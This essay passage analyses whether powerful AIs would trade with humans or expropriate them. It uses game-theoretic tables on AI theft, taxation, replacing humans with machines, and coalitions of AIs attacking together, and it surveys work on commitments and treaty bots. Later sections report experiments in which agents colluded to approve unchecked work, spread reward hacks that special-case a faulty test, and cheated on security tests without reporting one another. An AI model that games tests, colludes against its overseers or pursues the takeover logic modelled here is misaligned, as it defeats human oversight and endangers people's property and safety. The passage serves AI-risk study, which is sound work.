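| Position of humans | Value of the AI's options | Condition | Result if the condition holds | Result if it fails |
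|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Unpunished theft 100, trade 2, punished theft −100 | Punishment costs humans less than the theft does | Trade | Theft |
| They can flee to other AIs | Theft 100 once, then 10 a year; skimming 30 a year | *δ* is at least 0.78 | The AI takes a little every year | Theft, then flight |
| They are trapped under one AI | Theft 100 once, then 10 a year; taxation 30 a year | *δ* is at least 0.78 | Taxation | Theft, then poverty |
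| The AI has no lasting stake in them | Trade 2, ignoring them 1.5, robbing them of subsistence 1 | A later delivery keeps at least 75% of its value | Payment in advance | The AI ignores them and they live at subsistence |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted.

Even if this is right, it supports very little of the peaceful-trade argument, according to which people would keep their property. An AI that can skim or tax never trades, because it does better by taking things than by paying for them. A patient ruler would leave people enough to stay productive. Thompson accepts that this could amount to slavery, with the AI providing healthcare and education only as far as they raised output.

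Payment in advance brings back trade, but only under a different ranking of payoffs. When people can flee or are trapped, Thompson ranks even the AI's reduced takings (10 in the example) above trade (2). When the AI has to pay in advance, he ranks robbing people of what little they have below trade. If the first ranking still applied, the AI would rob them. Thompson argues that stealing from people who own almost nothing wastes effort the AI could use elsewhere. That is plausible, but the same reasoning should also apply to trapped people who have stopped producing.

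If people take the payment and then don't deliver, the AI in the model can seize only the little they have left. It also can't threaten people who refuse to work, though an AI strong enough to ignore every government presumably could.

### When machines can use the same land

Taxation and payment in advance protect people only if the AI wants what they produce more than it wants what they use up. Thompson argues that human work would be valuable because of comparative advantage, since a superintelligence would rather spend its computing power on designing nanomachines than on routine tasks. But it could build much simpler machines to do routine tasks such as mining zinc. Those machines would compete with humans for land and energy without using the superintelligence's own computing power.

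Suppose the AI can also replace people. In the first year it takes everything, which brings 100 units, and spends 200 on building machines. From the second year on, the machines use the same land and energy to produce 100 units a year, exactly as much as people did, and need 10 of these for upkeep. The table shows the total value today of each policy for three levels of patience.

| Discount factor | Tax people | Rob people | Replace people |
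|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | **110** | −10 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 140 | **260** |
| 0.95 | 600 | 290 | **1,610** |

Without the machines, an AI with a discount factor of 0.8 or 0.95 would tax people, as Thompson predicts. With them, taxation is not the best policy at any discount factor. The AI instead robs people if it is impatient and replaces them if it is patient. In Thompson's model, patience is good for humans because a patient AI values their future output, but here a patient AI values the machines' future output even more.

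Under taxation, people keep 70 of the 100 units they produce and the AI gets 30. The machines use up only 10 units, so they don't need to be better at mining than people. A very patient AI would prefer any machines that left it more than 30 units a year.

Taxation could still be the AI's better option if the machines were expensive enough. At a discount factor of 0.95, they would have to cost more than 1,210, about twelve years of everything people produce. They might also take years to build, and the AI would have good reason to tax or pay people in the meantime. Thompson's model may describe that period fairly well, but the AI could spend part of the revenue on building the machines that would end it.

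*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar point by comparing AI systems to an invasive species. Predators and their prey occupy different niches, but developers explicitly design AI systems to do what humans have traditionally done. Thompson's taxing AI is more like a predator that depends on its prey.

The threat to withhold future work fails for the same reason. People can refuse to mine zinc, but it would still be in the ground. An AI that gained 2 from trading with people and 1.5 from ignoring them would still have reason to remove them if their land were worth 90 a year to it.

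Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But they can't offer more each year than they produce beyond their own needs. If that surplus is 40, and polluting the land is worth 90 to the AI, they can't afford to stop it. An AI that nobody can punish might also take the payment and keep polluting.

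Even when a deal is possible, its terms depend on what each side would get without it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses this with the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, in which the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Suppose humans and an AI could produce 100 units together. If humans could produce 60 alone and the AI nothing, they would split the extra 40 equally, and humans would end up with 80. If the AI could instead take the land and produce 90 alone, leaving humans with nothing, they would split only the extra 10, and humans would end up with 5 of the same 100.

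### Promises made before anyone has won

Humans would therefore do better to settle the terms early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that rivals do this while nobody knows who will win. For example, the United States and China could agree that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. The paper argues that each would value a guaranteed 20% of later power and resources more than a 20% chance of controlling everything.

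The appeal of this deal depends on each side's attitude to risk. A country whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources would accept a sure 20% unless it thought it had more than about a 45% chance of winning everything. A party that valued every unit equally would be indifferent between a sure 20% and a 20% chance of everything. The proposal therefore suits governments better than the kind of AI that Bostrom worried about.

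MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that once superintelligence exists, the winner of the race will no longer have an incentive to share. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* applies it to humans and AI. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later, so the weakening party may prefer to fight while it still can. If nobody believes the promise to share, the race might lead to war before anyone wins.

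In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They find that most of the usual methods are weak.

A government can put its reputation at stake by publicly promising restraint. But countries punish broken promises mainly in their later dealings with one another, and a dominant country may not need those dealings. Voters also might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if their own country benefited.

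Spending a lot of money now to show good intentions doesn't work either. A country that secretly planned to dominate the others would willingly spend the same amount, since it would gain even more by avoiding an early war. The money would be gone whatever the country did later, so having spent it would not affect the country's decision whether to attack.

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties behind these failures. First, power shifts, so a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Second, intentions shift, so even a sincere promise may not last. Leaders are replaced, and those who stay may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

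In their formal model, a promise of restraint holds back an aggressive country only if the country would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. The country suffers this loss even if its attack succeeds, whereas an attacker suffers the loss *L* in the seizure condition only if its attack fails.

In the example with one AI at a power of 100, a penalty that applied only after a failed attack would have to be about 1,090 to deter the AI from attacking. A further loss of 82 would be enough if the AI was sure to suffer it for attacking, win or lose. This certain loss would never have to exceed 98, the value of the property minus the value of trade, however powerful the AI became.

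### What would bind the winner

The loss is certain only if something valuable stays out of the winner's control. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host country could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone.

The deposit would have to grow with the value of the property it protects. If human property in the example became ten times as valuable, the certain loss needed to protect it would rise from 82 to about 907. Patell and Guest speculate that a country might deposit things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts, or add to the deposit as its economy grew. The winner might also try to take the deposit back by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as its main attack, before the host could react.

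Another approach would make an attack harder to carry out or punish it automatically. Engineers might design weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, or a switch that cuts the power to military data centres when it detects a first strike by their owner. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. Under it, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

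Other countries would need to check that the restrictions worked and that the owner had no unrestricted weapons elsewhere. They would also have to trust that nobody could fool the sensors, and each side would have an incentive to argue for a test it secretly knew how to fool. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace, might be easier to agree on because it depends only on the missile's location.

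MacAskill and Moorhouse propose "treaty bots", independent AIs that would enforce an agreement between two countries. A treaty bot can enforce an agreement only if the winner can't overpower it, just as a deposit abroad works only if the host can destroy it in time. In both cases someone else can still hurt the winner, so part of the balance of power remains.

Patell and Guest concede that their most ambitious mechanisms go far beyond what governments would consider today. They are more hopeful about cases where adversaries are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would use one. Some reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war, even if it would not fully bind a country that became dominant.

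If the AI itself holds the advantage, an agreement between governments doesn't bind it. Developers would have to build the promise into the AI, for example by training it to refuse to help with conquest and to respect other countries' sovereignty. In one respect, an AI might keep such a promise better than a government, because its values can be stored and copied exactly, while a government's leaders change.

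However, developers cannot yet make AIs refuse reliably. An AI that designed its own successor might also leave out the restriction, unless the restriction covered successors. If developers made the restriction permanent, any mistake in it could become permanent too.

Unlike a foreign deposit, a restriction of this kind could bind even a completely dominant system. But it works by giving the AI the right motives, whereas Hanson wanted people to rely on institutions.

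## What happens if AIs form a coalition

In the example of ten equal AIs, a lone attacker would lose 80 on average, so each AI did better by trading with humans. But this assumed that the other nine would all resist. Suppose instead that several AIs attack together and share the gains and losses equally. As before, human property is worth 100, the attackers lose 100 in total if they fail, their chance of success equals their share of the power, and trade is worth 2 to each AI.

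| Attackers | Defenders | Chance of success | Expected total | Expected gain for each attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | −80 | −80 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 60% | +20 | **+3.3** |
| 7 | 3 | 70% | +40 | **+5.7** |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | +80 | **+8.9** |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | +100 | **+10** |

Five AIs would rather trade than attack together, because they expect to gain nothing from attacking. If a sixth joins the attack, each expects to gain about 3.3, which is more than the 2 it would get from trade, even though no individual AI has become stronger.

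The four defenders would then have a reason to change sides. A defender keeps its trade with humans, worth 2, only if the defence succeeds. The chance of that is 40%, so a defender can expect 0.8. If it joined the attack as the seventh member, it could expect 5.7. A coalition that reached six would therefore probably grow to ten, and ten AIs could take everything without a fight.

The number of separate AIs is thus a poor guide to how safe humans are. If 600 of a thousand small AIs always acted together, humans would be no better off than if six of ten did. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accordingly count any amount of powerful machinery as a single AI if it doesn't seriously compete with itself. They give this definition in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

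The threshold of six assumes that the attackers share a single penalty of 100 for a failed attack. If each attacker lost 100 instead, nine attackers against one would just break even, and only a coalition of all ten would attack.

A little human power would also help deter an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence by joining an alliance, and suggest that humans might too. If humans had a power of 1 and fought alongside four AIs, six attackers could expect only about 1.5 each. It would then take seven attackers to make an attack worthwhile.

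### AIs with a common origin

Hanson suggested that AIs would police each other. Bostrom replied that this might fail even in a slow takeoff, because later AIs built on the first one's discoveries would in effect be its "offspring". A malicious first AI could also steer the development of computers so that one set of values became common among later machines. They might then reach a "tacit consensus" on getting rid of humans.

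Bostrom considered three ways in which the first AI might have become malicious:

- **An accident or a programming mistake.** Later AIs might escape the fault if the first AI had little influence on how people built them.
- **A bad group that built it for military or commercial purposes.** Its success would make the group more powerful, so later AIs would probably get the same values.
- **Moral convergence.** Sufficiently intelligent minds might all come to value the same things, and these might favour annihilating humans.

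He concluded that policing would fail in the last two cases even if the first AI had hardly influenced the others. Machine police would therefore be most useful against a fault that affected only one AI.

The same reasoning applies to good values. If the first AI cared about people, its offspring might too, and they might all defend humans together. But human safety would then depend on the first AI's values, and the peaceful-trade argument was supposed to avoid that dependence.

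Similar values don't always make AIs allies. Two AIs that each want to own as many paperclips as possible are rivals, even if their code is identical. They would have no reason to fight if they both wanted the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, regardless of who owned them.

Today's AIs inherit some leanings from the models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Those built on Meta's Llama models favoured "agency", a psychological term for traits such as competence and self-assertion, while those built on Google's Gemma models favoured "communion", which covers warmth and ties to others. The difference remained even when the later training was identical. This supports Bostrom's claim about offspring, but also suggests that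 AIs descended from different models may keep some of their differences.

Traits can also pass from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to them. In one experiment, researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those sequences sometimes showed the same preference. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this happens most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that takes relatively little compute because it adjusts only a small set of numbers added to the model and leaves the original model unchanged. If that is right, AIs trained in other ways may be much less likely to inherit traits like this.

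### How alike today's models are

AIs from rival companies could also think alike because their developers use similar data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

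Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. For these three models, the result is about 1.4.

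This could be a serious problem for AIs that police each other. Suppose two of them each miss 8% of offences. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same offence only 0.64% of the time. But the three models made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, both AIs would miss about 5% of offences, so the second would catch fewer than half of those the first missed.

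Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause of the shared errors. Some might be mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model that answered correctly appear wrong.

Other studies found that models' errors were more independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reported a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how much patterning their answers shared. The least similar pairs scored about half as high on shared failure as the most similar pairs, though still above chance. People who wanted AIs to check one another could therefore choose models that differ, which would help more than adding models.

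The similarity between models is also easy to overestimate. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas still passed the earlier paper's threshold for similarity, because they answered the same request. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this.

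Shared errors and similar phrasing don't imply shared aims. Evidence about models' values is more relevant to a coalition. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 everyday dilemmas, with options that represented values such as security, power and benevolence. The correlation between any two models' overall choices was at least 0.99, whereas between pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this difference may arise because each person answered only about a hundred questions, while each model answered thousands.

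The models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with those of the human participants. So if these models did act together because of their common values, they might well act to protect people. But the values they chose in the dilemmas correlated only weakly, at 0.32, with the ones they endorsed in a questionnaire. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also found that models' preferences shift substantially with the setting in which people use them.

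Current AI models learned largely from human writing, which gives them a common starting point. A superintelligence that learned mostly from its own experiments might be less like its rivals, or more like them if there were one best way to reason. Tests of current models can't settle which of these would happen.

### Agreements that AIs could check

AIs with different origins and goals could still agree to attack together. Suppose two AIs have powers of 6 and 4, and fighting over 100 units would destroy 20 of them. The stronger could expect 48 units from a fight and the weaker 32. Both would be better off splitting the 100 units 60 to 40.

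Human rivals often fail to reach such deals because they disagree about who would win or don't trust each other to keep the agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs might solve the trust problem by inspecting each other's minds to see whether a promise is honest. If existing minds were too hard to read, the AIs could redesign themselves so that others could check them.

According to Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), Yudkowsky expects AIs to reach agreements that give each at least as much as it could get through conflict. Ideally, they would read one another's code, negotiate, and adopt a shared utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every outcome.

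The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* doubts that AIs could coordinate by reading each other's code, which it compares to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Today's AIs consist of billions of numbers that even their developers mostly can't interpret, and they may not contain a separate utility function for anyone to read. An AI would also have to know that the other was really running the code it had shared.

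But AIs may not need such strong guarantees. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs with conflicting goals could join forces without reading each other's code. Human allies also cooperate without such guarantees. For example, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together despite deep mutual distrust, and their alliance broke down soon after they won.

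### Merging into one AI

In July 2008, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed that AIs could merge to avoid having to trust each other for long (Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*). He compared two AIs with two companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to keep bargaining, enforcing contracts and guessing what the other side knows. Merging avoids much of this, but the new company then has to make sure that its managers and employees serve it instead of themselves.

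Two AIs could avoid this last cost by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and giving it everything they own. They would have to check its design only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI was running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

Choosing the weights could be difficult. Say one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and a unit of metal makes either three paperclips or two staples. With equal weights, the new AI would score 1.5 for turning the unit into paperclips and 1 for turning it into staples, so it would make only paperclips, and the AI that wanted staples would get none. The two might do better to have the new AI use a fixed share of the metal for each product.

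Dai also considered minds that couldn't merge but could rewrite themselves. They could all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had. This process might stop when only two blocs were left, because no third party would remain. Such a world would still be multipolar, but humans could be in danger if either bloc was strong enough to rob them.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that several AIs might become one, for example by building a successor together or by fusing their minds directly. They don't claim that a single AI will necessarily emerge, and they call the question hard.

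Merging would end the AIs' rivalry. It would also affect the laws that AIs might use to keep the peace among themselves, under which Hanson had hoped humans could live safely. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use such laws.

Dai also noted that an AI that lets people switch it off or change it apparently couldn't merge with one that refuses human control, because the merged AI couldn't both accept and refuse that control. This might keep the controllable AI out of a hostile coalition, but would also put it at a disadvantage if merging made the others more powerful.

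### What could break a coalition apart

Members of a coalition might fight over the human property they seized. If there were six, four of them could exclude the other two and each raise their share from 16.7% to 25%. Six AIs facing four defenders would do better to trade if infighting would destroy more than about 13% of the property's value. But a coalition of all ten AIs, with nobody resisting it, could lose almost 80% of that value and still gain more than by trading.

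An AI might also refuse to join because it feared being the next victim. Assadi expects this fear to protect Alaskans from the other 49 states. It would matter most to AIs that were weak or expected to become obsolete.

Humans could reward AIs that informed on a plot. If one member of a coalition of six informed and changed sides, the split would be five against five, and the coalition would no longer gain by attacking. In the example, a reward of 1.4 would be enough, since the informer would also keep its 2 from trade. But if all ten AIs were plotting, five would have to change sides.

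Yudkowsky and Soares reject this plan in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* They imagine a few children who govern a city of sociopaths and reward informers from a chest of treasure. The rewards work only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Rewarding AIs that inform is therefore most useful early, before the plotting AIs can seize what humans have promised to pay.

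The law could forbid AIs to collude, as Moravec's antitrust clauses did. Human cartels are fragile partly because courts won't enforce their agreements, so each company can secretly undercut the others.

Most of these obstacles would be much weaker if AIs could verify each other's promises:

| Obstacle | What verification would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fights over the spoils | AIs could fix the shares in advance and check that nobody plans to change them | They would still have to agree on the shares |
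| Fear of being next | AIs could bind themselves never to attack a fellow member | AIs outside the agreement would still have reason to fear it |
| Informing | Members could check that none of them would inform | The first approach would be risky, and an AI that valued humans might inform without a reward |
| Law against collusion | AIs wouldn't need courts to enforce their agreement | The law could still work if its enforcers were stronger than the coalition, or stopped it from forming |

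Verification would also help AIs that wanted to keep the peace by letting them make a binding agreement to resist any attacker. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) thinks that a fairly stable balance among many AIs is possible and that coalitions are one of the things that could stop a single AI from becoming dominant.

The peaceful-trade argument depends on AIs cooperating well enough to punish an attacker, but not cooperating to attack humans. Better ways of cooperating make both the punishment and a joint attack easier. In the example, an agreement to defend humans preserves trade worth 2 to each AI, while an attack by all ten gives each 10, so AIs that cared only about resources would choose the attack.

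### Rule-breaking in groups of today's agents

Experiments with current AIs show that agents can reach harmful or forbidden arrangements with very little discussion. In an experiment described in Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, Shi, Zhang and Yang had pairs of agents check each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after seeing a complete log, but the logs were too long to send through the chat. The pair earned shared bonus points for each correct verdict, so following the rule meant giving up points. In 94% of the task series, the agents colluded at least once to approve work without the log.

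Agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash usually negotiated openly to break the rule. Those running Claude Opus 4.6 more often broke it at the same time without discussing it, which resembles Bostrom's tacit consensus. However, most of the work they approved was correct, and the rules put honest agents at an unusually large disadvantage.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. An agent could cheat by writing code that detected the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

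When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

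Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When agents could see one cheater and received no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. With one warning, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, only 2 did. In another experiment, where the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Agents that warn others might therefore stop a plot while it is small but have little effect once most of the group treats it as normal.

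Agents don't always inform on each other, though. About 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated to cheat on security tests, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

Vaid's agents made no agreement, took no risks for one another and divided no spoils, so they did not form the kind of coalition that matters for the peaceful-trade argument. Each may simply have copied a method that worked. About 80% of them ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results are mostly about how copies of one model influence each other. Still, the results show that testing AIs one at a time can badly underestimate how many will break a rule in a group. A superintelligence might be less easily influenced by what others do, but developers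 could not establish that by testing it alone.

The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. A mixed population might therefore include some AIs that refuse to join the rest, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In the example of ten equal AIs, at least five would have to refuse reliably for an attack by the others not to be worthwhile.

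## Whether peace among AIs would cover humans

Suppose the balance lasts, so that ten AIs have a power of 1 each, none outgrows the others, and they don't merge or attack one another. An AI that robbed a rival would face nine opponents. Hanson predicted roughly this world in 1996, when he wrote that AIs would police each other, but he didn't explain why they would do so when the victim was human.

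In the original example, an attack on human property lost 80 on average because the other nine AIs resisted it. The result changes if those AIs defend only one another.

| AIs that defend humans | Attacker's chance of success | Expected gain from attacking | Gain from trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | −80 | **+2** |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | **+2** |
| 0 | 100% | **+100** | +2 |

With no defenders, the attacker gives up 2 in trade and takes 100 without risk. The peace among the AIs continues. If the others worried that the loot would make one AI too strong, they could all agree to take 10 each.

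### Why another AI might step in

Each bystander AI was also trading with humans, so it loses a little if humans are robbed of everything, but this gives it very little reason to fight. If its trade with humans is worth 2, being the first to defend them is worth 1, because that raises the chance of stopping the robbery from zero to 50%. Being the ninth is worth only about 0.02, because that raises the chance from 88.9% to 90%. If an AI would lose more than 1 by joining the fight, it will not join for the sake of trade.

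AIs could have a much stronger motive to defend humans if they fear being robbed next. Suppose each AI owns property worth 1,000 and joining the fight costs 10. The first defender benefits overall if letting the robbery of humans go unpunished would raise its own risk of losing everything by more than 1.8 percentage points. One defender is enough to make trading the better choice for the attacker, so even a slight fear of being next could protect humans.

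Moravec's police clauses would have made defence a legal duty. Without such a duty, humans depend on at least one AI believing that a robbery of humans makes its own property less safe.

### Short people and tall people

Hanson gave a reason for this belief in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). In his scenario, uploads borrow money to buy their computer brains and bodies, and ordinary people live partly on the repayments. Hanson asked what would happen if the uploads refused to pay and seized everyone else's capital as well. He compared this to children refusing to repay their student loans or fund Social Security, the American state pension, and to short people killing all the tall people.

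He wrote that most societies contain many groups that could take over by force if their members coordinated, but that this rarely happens. Short people, for example, have tall friends, and they know that if they killed the tall people tonight, "all the blond people might go next week".

Height suits this argument because it has no natural dividing line. If the shorter half of a population killed the taller half, those just below the middle would become the tallest. Only the very shortest could feel safe, so most people have a reason to oppose the first killing.

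If AIs robbed humans, other AIs would be frightened only if they thought the robbery might establish a rule broad enough to cover them too, such as that the weak or the useless own nothing. Hanson's argument therefore depends on a blurred line between humans and machines. The line was blurred in his scenario because uploads were copies of human minds and would remember human lives. AIs built from scratch would have much less in common with people, but Hanson added in a footnote that a similar argument applied to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

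His other reason was integration. He wrote that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities under another group's government, and slaves. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to lend and sell through the same institutions. He added that it might be unwise to banish them to "space, the seas, or the attic", tax them especially heavily or treat them as property.

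This conflicts with Sandberg's 1996 suggestion that machines would leave humans alone because they would live in the asteroid belt. Distance would reduce competition for land and energy, but also leave the machines with few human partners and make it obvious who belonged to which side.

### The same law for both

Fifteen years later, Hanson described how readily people draw that line. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that most of his law and economics students wanted future robots to be weak, short-lived and easily killed. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself, they said he should lose all human privileges.

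Hanson thought the students were worrying about the wrong thing. Someone who had to move to another country would look for good prices, useful work and little crime, and wouldn't much care how its people answered surveys about their values. As long as robots were not vastly more capable than people, he argued, people should want them to be able, law-abiding partners. Once robots were vastly more capable, humans would be more like someone choosing a country to retire to, with few skills to offer and mostly needing the residents to respect their property.

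His condition was that the machines "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. People could then live comfortably on their savings, even if they no longer mattered much.

However, a law can protect most owners and still make exceptions. As Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, American courts enforce the contracts of immigrants who cannot vote, and in most states a child can cancel a contract that would bind an adult. Slave-owning societies went further and protected the property of free people while treating other people as property. A law that excluded humans would be easy to write, so Hanson's retirees are safe only if the AIs would lose by introducing it.

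Assadi argues that peace among AIs would cover humans. He describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. Even if humans did no work and lived entirely on investments, taking their wealth would weaken an arrangement that also protects AIs. But Assadi accepts that this argument fails if AIs can easily switch to a different focal point. For example, they might recognise property only for beings with a superhuman ability to coordinate.

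In the example, if ten AIs agreed to divide human property equally among themselves, each would gain 10 and lose 2 in trade. The resulting legal upheaval would deter them only if it cost each AI more than 8. For an AI that owned 1,000, this is only 0.8% of its wealth, and the upheaval could easily cost that much if humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies and owed each other money.

If each AI owned 100,000, a disruption of 0.008% would be enough. Human property could therefore become safer as it shrank to a tiny part of the economy, if losses from disruption grew with the AIs' wealth. This is probably the best argument for Hanson's view. But the AIs would bear those losses once and keep the property permanently, and they could reduce the disruption by planning the change in advance. They could also start with assets that only humans owned, such as farmland, whose seizure would disrupt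 little else.

One reader replied to Hanson that a shared law would not survive under a singleton, but might if AIs were plentiful and competed. The reader thought the law would need effective ways to prevent centralised power. Such safeguards might preserve the law among AIs, but they would not guarantee that it protected humans.

### The hen and the mice

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could easily leave humans out of a peace among themselves. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* considers whether an AI that stole from humans would become known to other AIs as a thief. They answer that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he steals from people. Two AIs could agree to respect each other's belongings without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans.

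In the example, the robbery would then not raise any AI's own risk at all, rather than raising it by 1.8 percentage points. AIs that could inspect one another's minds would have even less need to judge a partner by how it treated humans.

The comparison with the hen leaves out an important difference, which is that farmers have never made contracts with hens, whereas AIs would probably have spent years paying humans and obeying human courts. An AI that suddenly stopped would be breaking a rule it had followed, and other AIs might reasonably wonder whether it would break other rules too. They might be less worried if everyone had long expected the arrangement with humans to end.

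The second example in the supplement is about a law that already exists. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city that legally belongs mostly to mice, which make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. The human residents must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power, although nobody could say when or how. They argue that laws tend to change when they give control to those who can't keep it.

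Owners can lose control of their wealth without any change in the law. Suppose mice legally owned a city's money and their runs across a board counted as decisions about how to spend it. The human residents could appoint themselves trustees, interpret every run to suit themselves, and spend the money on things they said were good for mice. Humans are much better placed than mice, because they can understand a contract, notice a theft and warn others about it. But AIs that managed human wealth could do something similar without setting a precedent for open robbery, because humans would keep legal title to their property.

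### Pensioners and conquered peoples

The example of pensioners seems to support Hanson. They own a great deal, though many no longer work and they could not defeat younger people in a fight. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson hoped that humans would become "the retirees of this new world", in which most workers are ems, his word for uploads. He thought ems might be reluctant to rob humans if both relied on closely connected legal, financial and political systems and had many social ties.

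But pensioners can vote, they have children and grandchildren among the workers, and workers expect to grow old themselves. Hanson acknowledged in the book that ems would not expect to become human, but replied that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways to humans. Hanson's reply, like Assadi's about obsolete AIs, would help only if AIs expected to be overtaken. Pensioners can also lose out gradually. In 1983 the United States Congress voted to raise the age for a full state pension from 65 to 67, and nobody took this as an attack on property in general.

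The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that ems would think so fast that they would experience millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%, which implies about a hundred generations a year. At that rate, humans would have a 90% chance of keeping their property for 50 years only if the risk per generation were about one in 47,000.

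Caplan's calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, but a custom that had survived a thousand generations might be very secure. Hanson replied that he had meant the book to be less reassuring than Caplan took it to be. He could say little about what would come after the age of em, even if humans survived the year or two it might last.

The history of conquest is much less encouraging. Yudkowsky and Soares note that until relatively recently, people did not respect the property even of humans from other cultures. The European empires of the 1880s are a good test because they had roughly comparable power and dealt with one another through treaties. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, they agreed on rules for claiming territory on the African coast, and no African ruler took part. The agreement made the empires less likely to fight each other over Africa, and so made it safer for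 them to take land there. These seizures did not lead Belgians to expect that France would take their property too.

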